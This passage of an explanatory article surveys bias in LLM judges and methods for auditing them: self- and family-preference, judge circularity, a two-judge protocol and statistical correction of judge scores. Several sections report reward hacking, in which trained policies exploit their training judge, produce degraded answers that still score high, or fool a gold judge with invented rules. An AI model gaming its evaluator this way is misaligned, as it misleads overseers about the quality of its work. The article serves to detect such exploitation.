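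One wrong answer may be more convincing than another, but Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only cases in which both models had given the same wrong answer. Chen and colleagues had found that reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to favour their own wrong answers, but with the control in place this benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen judges favoured themselves more after reasoning.

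This is fairly reassuring for a leaderboard, because a judge that misses every model's mistakes equally often does not favour its own model. It is much less reassuring for self-rewarding training, where the policy is rewarded for a wrong answer whether the judge favours its own outputs or simply misses the error.

### Self-preference without an answer key

Open-ended questions require another way to hold quality constant. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models and kept pairs of answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in similar pairs written by other models.

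Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Self-preference is therefore not universal among capable judges. However, the measure is weak in that it relies on two language models to decide which answers were equally good, and in that it gives the same score to a model that merely prefers its own style as to one that recognises its own work.

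Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written answers so that writing style could not affect the scores. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered its score, regardless of which model had made it. Hiding the author's name should therefore remove one source of bias, but judges can still respond to familiar writing.

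A detailed rubric does not remove the bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned the unit tests for programming problems into yes-or-no criteria and asked judges whether a program would pass each one. They divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5 and 6 for GPT-OSS-120B, although GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall. GPT-5's ratio can be this large partly because it makes few errors on other models' programs. Its own failures may also be unusually hard to spot, though Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after controlling for difficulty.

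On simple instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas, the ratios were mostly close to 1. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. Some judges, including Llama 4 Maverick, scored their own answers more harshly. Pairwise comparison produced more self-preference than rubrics did, perhaps because a judge can identify its own answer more easily when it also sees another model's.

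### Preference for the family

A developer who avoids using the same model twice may still use two from one family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied this situation with judges and answers from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers.

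Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges scored the same family's answers. All four families received more credit from their own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and controlling for human ratings did not reduce this advantage. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available credit, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, so the advantage was about 7.6 points for both families. Comparing the credit a judge gives its own family with the credit it gives other families would mostly measure quality, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Qwen would look heavily biased by that measure, since its judge gave other families an average of 46%, and Yi would look fair, since its judge gave them 50.1%.

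Familiarity seems to explain much of this bias. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own model family as to text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although text that is more predictable to a judge could also be better by that judge's standards.

The judges also reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in them.

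Choosing an evaluator from an unrelated model family keeps family preference out of the final score but does not remove it from the policy. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), for example, a Qwen judge supplied the rewards for training a Qwen caregiver agent, and Claude Opus 4.7 evaluated the result. The researchers still worried that training had optimised the agent for Qwen's stylistic preferences, so they had DeepSeek-V3.2 rescore some of its output.

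### Judges inside the systems they rate

A judge can also become related to the systems it evaluates after it has been validated. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) makes this argument about information retrieval, the study of search systems. Researchers first check a judge against human assessors on existing systems and find good agreement. Developers then build the judge into new systems, for instance to reorder search results or filter training data. The new systems improve, even by human standards. But the judge's scores now partly reflect how much of its own signal a system contains, and the original validation did not cover systems of that kind. In Dietz's deliberately absurd example, BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, would earn a perfect score if its own top 20 results defined which documents were relevant.

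Clarke and Dietz simulated the problem in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024). They had Umbrela, a language-model judge of relevance, reorder the results of the systems submitted to a 2024 retrieval competition. Umbrela then scored twelve systems above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while human assessors scored the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) reports that Umbrela and human assessors ranked the original systems very similarly, but no longer agreed on the order of the top systems after the reordering. Developers can also deliberately build submissions to suit the judge. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes one that came 5th under the automatic evaluation and 28th under human assessment.

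The simulation is an extreme case because the systems had access to the verdicts that later graded them. A policy trained with a judge's rewards has only learned to anticipate the judge's verdicts, so its score should be less inflated. Dietz also argues that a whole field can drift this way as more developers adopt the same judges, but this has not yet been measured. The claim is plausible for post-training, where a few popular models generate the data, supply the rewards and grade the results.

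Dietz doubts that technical safeguards will hold for long, since developers can build a panel of judges or a varied set of prompts into their systems as easily as into an evaluation. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* adds that judges from different model families still share pretraining data. Dietz argues that human judgment can't become a reusable component in the same way. This seems too strong for existing judgments, because developers routinely train reward models on human labels. The claim holds better for new judgments of current systems, which Dietz wants evaluators to collect in every cycle.

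## Checking that an evaluation is independent

To check whether an evaluation is independent, a developer can trace which models shaped the policy and compare the judge's verdicts with evidence that no model produced. Tracing takes little effort, but it finds only the links that someone has disclosed. The comparison requires human effort or an answer key, but it is the only way to find out how often the judge is wrong.

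### Recording each model's role

The developer should record the exact version of the model used for each job: writing the prompts, writing the trajectories, filtering them, writing the rubrics, supplying the reward and grading the finished policy. The developer then looks up each model's family, its base model and the models whose output it learned from. The record should include distillation because, as the leakage scores showed, a judge can overrate a student even when the student learned from it only through another model. The evaluation judge should not be related in any of these ways to the policy, the generator or the training judge.

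If a developer has 30 checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) and releases the one that the evaluation judge scores highest, that judge has become a weak training signal. The published score should then come from new prompts, and preferably from another judge.

Companies rarely disclose everything that went into a model, so an audit can't prove that two models are unrelated. Some of the evidence should therefore come from checks that don't use a model judge. For the museum prompt, a program can count the artifacts, a person can look each one up in a catalogue, and curators can compare lists without knowing which model wrote them. For programming tasks, the developer can run tests.

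Two projects from 2026 disclosed enough detail for their evaluations to be audited. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes an agent that answers viewers' questions on Taobao Live, a Chinese live-shopping service. In *ACTREVIEW*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find a weakness in a scientific paper and suggest how to fix it.

| Role | Taobao Live agent | ActReview |
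|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3-8B |
| Training text | DeepSeek-V4-pro | GPT-5.4, rewriting human reviews |
| Filter | A judge, model not named | Automatic filters |
| Criteria for the reward | Four fixed dimensions | Rubrics by GPT-5.4 |
| Reward | DeepSeek-V4-flash | GPT-5.4, plus format checks |
| Final evaluation | DeepSeek-V4-pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-max, by majority | GPT-5.4 |
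| Human labels | 482 interactions | 200 comparison cases and 175 new cases |

The Taobao Live team separates five roles (teacher, filter, reward judge, final judge and human labellers) and keeps its reward judge off the final panel. It acknowledges one overlap, that DeepSeek-V4-pro both taught the policy and has one of the three final votes. That vote settles the result whenever the other two voters disagree, though the team defends the overlap on the grounds that one vote can't decide a case alone. If the other two disagreed on 6% of replies and DeepSeek-V4-pro always voted for its student, all of those cases would go in the student's favour. By comparison, the student's average score beat the best rival's by only 1.8 points (94.8 against 93.0).

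The reward judge comes from the same model family as the teacher, and Qwen3.7-max comes from the same family as the policy, so GLM-5.2 is the only voter without an evident connection. However, all three voters are also compared with the policy, so a preference for their own answers would count against it.

The panel agreed with human labels on 82.2% of judgments about whether a reply was effective. The team had refined the judge on the same 482 interactions, so agreement on new ones may well be lower.

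The team also collected evidence without a model judge. In a blind test on 100 requests, the annotator preferred the new system 35 times and the old one once, with 64 ties. In an online experiment with nearly two million visitors, the new system raised product-page views per visitor by 0.91%. Both tests compare whole systems, including the prompts and tools around the model. They support launching the product, but the claim that training raised the model's score from 80.3 to 94.8 still depends on the panel.

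ActReview has far more overlap, because GPT-5.4 rewrote the training data, wrote the rubrics, scored the rollouts and compared the finished models. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation and checked how much it mattered. They had human annotators and Claude, which played no part in training, repeat GPT-5.4's comparisons of ActReview with three rival systems on 200 cases. GPT-5.4, Claude and the annotators all preferred ActReview to every rival. GPT-5.4's win rates differed from the human ones by 1.81 points on average and Claude's by 1.88, so GPT-5.4 did not stand out as biased. But the two models' largest differences from the human win rates were less similar. Against one rival, GPT-5.4 preferred ActReview's suggestions as more actionable 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for Claude and 77.3% for people.

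The best evidence that ActReview's improvement is real comes from a further test that removed GPT-5.4 from the evaluation. Reviewers read 50 recent papers without seeing the original reviews and identified 175 weaknesses. Annotators then rated each model's comments from 0 to 2 without knowing which model had written them. ActReview scored 1.68 for usefulness, against 1.34 for GPT-5.1 with a structured prompt, and the two scored nearly the same for technical correctness (1.66 and 1.64).

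The annotators also found that ActReview presented a revision as strictly necessary when it was only one option in 17.1% of cases, three times as often as GPT-5.1. The win rates had not shown this habit. An independent evaluation can reveal habits like this that a policy learned during training.

*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes a record, or card, for each version of a system in a high-stakes field such as criminal justice. The judge should come from a different model family than the generator and have at least the same reasoning level, on a scale from 0 to 4 that the developer defines. Neither condition is enforceable, and a team may break either one because of cost, but the card must record that choice.

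These conditions apply to the model that writes the output, not to the models whose answers it was trained on. If a developer fine-tuned a Llama model on GPT-4o's answers, GPT-4o could still serve as its judge, because the two belong to different families. The framework also uses the judge's scores to revise the prompt and rubric for the next version. After several rounds, the system may fit the judge's preferences without any change to its weights. The cards offer some protection by reporting how much the judge's score differs from the human score on each criterion and how much each score has changed since the previous version.

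### Following two judges through training

An audit describes the models, while the two-judge protocol looks for the effect of circularity in the scores. Yang and colleagues used it to measure reward hacking in their experiments on rubric dropout. The steps are simple:

- Choose prompts that the policy will not see in training.
- Save the policy's answers to them at regular intervals, such as every 20 steps.
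- Score the same answers with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another family, using the same rubric.
- Plot both scores and the gap between them.

The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for scoring every rollout. Both judges' versions and instructions should stay fixed, because a change in either judge could be mistaken for a change in the policy.

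Suppose the training judge always gives 10 points too many and the stronger judge always gives 3 too many. The gap between their scores is 7 points at every checkpoint, however good or bad the answers are. A constant gap is therefore little evidence for or against reward hacking. A widening gap means at least one judge's error is changing as the policy changes.

This argument needs a qualification for judges that accept or reject answers, because a fixed error rate doesn't produce a fixed gap. Suppose a training judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the stronger judge makes no mistakes.

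| Situation | Stronger judge | Training judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 67.5% | 17.5 points |
| Quality rises, same error rates | 60% | 73% | 13 points |
| Quality falls, same error rates | 40% | 62% | 22 points |
| Quality falls, training judge accepts 65% of wrong answers | 40% | 77% | 37 points |

In the third row, the gap widens even though the training judge is as accurate as before on each kind of answer. The training judge's score still falls along with quality, and the curves move in opposite directions only in the last row. A widening gap is a reason to investigate, but a training score that rises while the other score falls is much stronger evidence that the policy is exploiting the judge.

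Yang and colleagues saw the stronger pattern in their medical run without dropout. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.

They also tracked the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected. At step 600 this was 41.5%, while the reverse happened for only 2.5%. Counting the two kinds of disagreement separately is useful because they can cancel out in the overall rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge that checked whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue wrongly accepted 8 titles and wrongly rejected 16. The overall rate was off by only 4 points, despite 24 mistakes in about 200 verdicts.

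The protocol depends on the stronger judge's errors staying roughly constant, but they may not, as shown by the policy that fooled its own gold judge with invented rules. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and also examined the answers directly. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question hit the length limit. A person can confirm that kind of decline without trusting either judge.

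### Agreement between judges

Showing that a second judge agrees with the first isn't enough to defend an evaluation, although developers often do this. The following made-up results for 100 answers show why.

| Answers | Both accept | Only judge A accepts | Only judge B accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 correct | 56 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 wrong | 24 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The judges agree on 92 of the 100 answers, and each accepts 84, but only 60 are correct. Adjusting for chance doesn't reveal the problem. Two unrelated judges that each accept 84% of answers would agree about 73% of the time, so the chance-corrected agreement is 0.70, which researchers usually call substantial. The problem shows up only when we compare the verdicts with the truth and find that each judge is right 72% of the time.

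ActReview's cross-check has a milder version of this pattern. When comparing diagnoses for overall quality, GPT-5.4 agreed with people 81.0% of the time and Claude 81.7%, but the two models agreed with each other 86.5% of the time. If each model's disagreements with people were unrelated to the other's, the models would agree with each other at most about 70% of the time. The models evidently share some preferences that the annotators don't. Annotator mistakes could explain part of the extra agreement, since a wrong human label makes both models look wrong.

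More judges don't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine judges correlate and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

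*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents recognise when not to act, shows how to check a judge against both other models and human labels. GPT-5.4 graded the responses and was also one of the models tested. The researchers therefore had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 regrade about 520 responses from each of three models. Their verdicts matched GPT-5.4's 91.9% to 96.9% of the time. GPT-5.4 did not seem to favour GPT-5.5, a model from its own family, which scored 52.6% under GPT-5.4, 51.2% under Haiku and 55.2% under GLM-5.

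The two best models changed places when Haiku graded them. Agreement rates can't show which order is right, but human labels for 277 responses give some guidance. GPT-5.4 matched the human majority 97.1% of the time, GLM-5 94.2% and Haiku 87.7%. A majority vote of the three matched it 94.6% of the time, so replacing GPT-5.4 with this more diverse panel would have made the grading less accurate. A judge's connection to the models under test is a reason to check it for bias, but doesn't prove that it is biased.

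A judge that must commit to its own answer without seeing the candidate response is closer to independent, but only on problems it can solve.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Human labels can also correct a judge's score. The method comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. It uses two properties of the judge:

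- Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.
- Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, or one minus the false-positive rate.

Written with these two properties, the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

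Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a policy's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The share of answers that are actually correct is 0.30/0.55, or about 55%. If training has cut the specificity to 0.35 and the judge still accepts 70%, the correct share is 0.05/0.30, or about 17%.

| Specificity | True rate when the judge accepts 70% |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 71% |
| 0.60 | 55% |
| 0.45 | 38% |
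| 0.35 | 17% |
| 0.30 | 0% |

In the last row the judge accepts 70% of wrong answers, so it would report 70% even if every answer were wrong.

Using old error rates after training can make a decline look like an improvement. Suppose the judge accepted 60% of answers before training, when its specificity was 0.60, giving a corrected rate of 36%. After training, the judge accepts 70%. A developer who reuses the old calibration will report a rise from 36% to 55%. If specificity has in fact fallen to 0.35, the true rate has dropped to 17%. A fall of about this size occurred in Zhou's self-play experiment, where the judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%, so its specificity fell from 0.35 to 0.09. The developer must therefore measure the judge's error rates again on the trained policy's own answers.

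Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when a new set of answers contains a different share of correct ones, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether the answer is correct. Training against a judge tends to violate that condition, because it replaces wrong answers that the judge rejects with wrong answers that the judge accepts.

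A judge's error rates can also differ between two models that were not trained against it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was better by 4.8 percentage points, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points that excluded the true difference.

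The reason is that the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J, and a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. With the trained policy's J of 0.30 in the example above, a one-point error in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 3.3 points.

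Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. A clear difference in J rules out shared error rates, but finding no clear difference does not make it safe to assume them. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J could have been due to chance, the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead.

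### Confidence intervals and the number of human labels

A corrected score is uncertain both because the judge graded a limited number of answers and because people labelled a limited number. Lee and colleagues combine the two sources:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate among n judged answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ wrong answers, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct ones. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of θ. Having the judge grade more answers shrinks only the first term, so a benchmark with a million judged answers can still have a wide interval if it has few human labels.

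Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points. The corrected rate in that example is zero, so the interval can extend only upward, and most cases need more labels.

An alternative called PPI++ starts from human labels on a random sample of the policy's own answers and uses the judge only to refine the result:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

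Suppose people accept 17% of 200 sampled answers, while the judge accepts 72% of the sample and 70% of all the answers. The sampled answers seem slightly easier to pass than the rest, so the estimate should come down a little. The method chooses λ to minimise the variance, and λ is smaller when the judge is less accurate. Here J is 0.30 and λ is about 0.2, so the estimate falls only from 17% to 16.6%.

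The table compares the methods for a judge that accepts 70% of 2,000 answers, with 200 human labels. The correction uses labels for 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and the other two methods use labels for a random sample of the policy's answers. The figures are approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.95 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.60 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.35 |
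|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated true rate | 72% | 55% | 17% |
| Corrected judge score | ±4.3 | ±9.7 | ±26.9 |
| Human labels alone | ±6.2 | ±6.9 | ±5.2 |
| PPI++ | ±3.4 | ±5.7 | ±5.0 |

With an accurate judge, both ways of using its verdicts beat human labels alone. With the judge that training has made less accurate, the corrected score is nearly useless, and human labels alone are more than five times as precise. The correction is attractive mainly because a developer can reuse the labels for other models, but training against the judge makes that reuse unsafe. After such training, new labels on the policy's own answers are a better choice, whether or not the developer then uses PPI++ to refine them.

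Fiedler's results support this choice. PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead in biology, although it put the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and it was the most reliable of the methods across both subjects. Fiedler notes that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found it more efficient than the older correction. The drawback is that each new model needs its own human labels.

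The older correction can work well when a judge is accurate and its task is stable. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether comments from two reviewers of the same paper were similar. Against 164 human-labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, and the researchers used these figures to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. They obtained intervals by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling the 82 papers and drawing new error rates. Resampling whole papers matters because comments on one paper resemble each other, so the pairs carry less information than the same number of independent pairs would. Resampling whole prompts matters for the same reason when a benchmark has several answers to each prompt.

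A large set of labels can also include too few of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled examples of titles missing from one film catalogue. A specificity estimated from three examples can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. After correction, three of the four rates for that catalogue fell below zero, and the researchers kept the raw rates as their main result. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of ten labels of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty.

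Having few labels also makes it hard to detect small drops in the judge's accuracy. If people identify 50 wrong answers from before training and 50 from after, a fall in specificity from 0.60 to 0.35 will be statistically significant about three times in four. Detecting a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 as reliably takes nearly 400 wrong answers from each stage.

The labels must also be independent of the judge. In the study of recommenders, the form that people filled in showed the judge's verdict, which may have biased their answers toward it. The researchers tested for this bias, but had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Hiding the verdict avoids this risk and requires no extra work.

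People can also apply a rubric inconsistently. Komarla and Szymanski let a team exclude human scores from the result until the reviewers agree well enough. Low agreement may mean that the rubric is unclear, in which case the team should rewrite it. It may also mean that experts really do disagree, in which case reporting the spread of their scores is more accurate than rewriting the rubric until the disagreement disappears.
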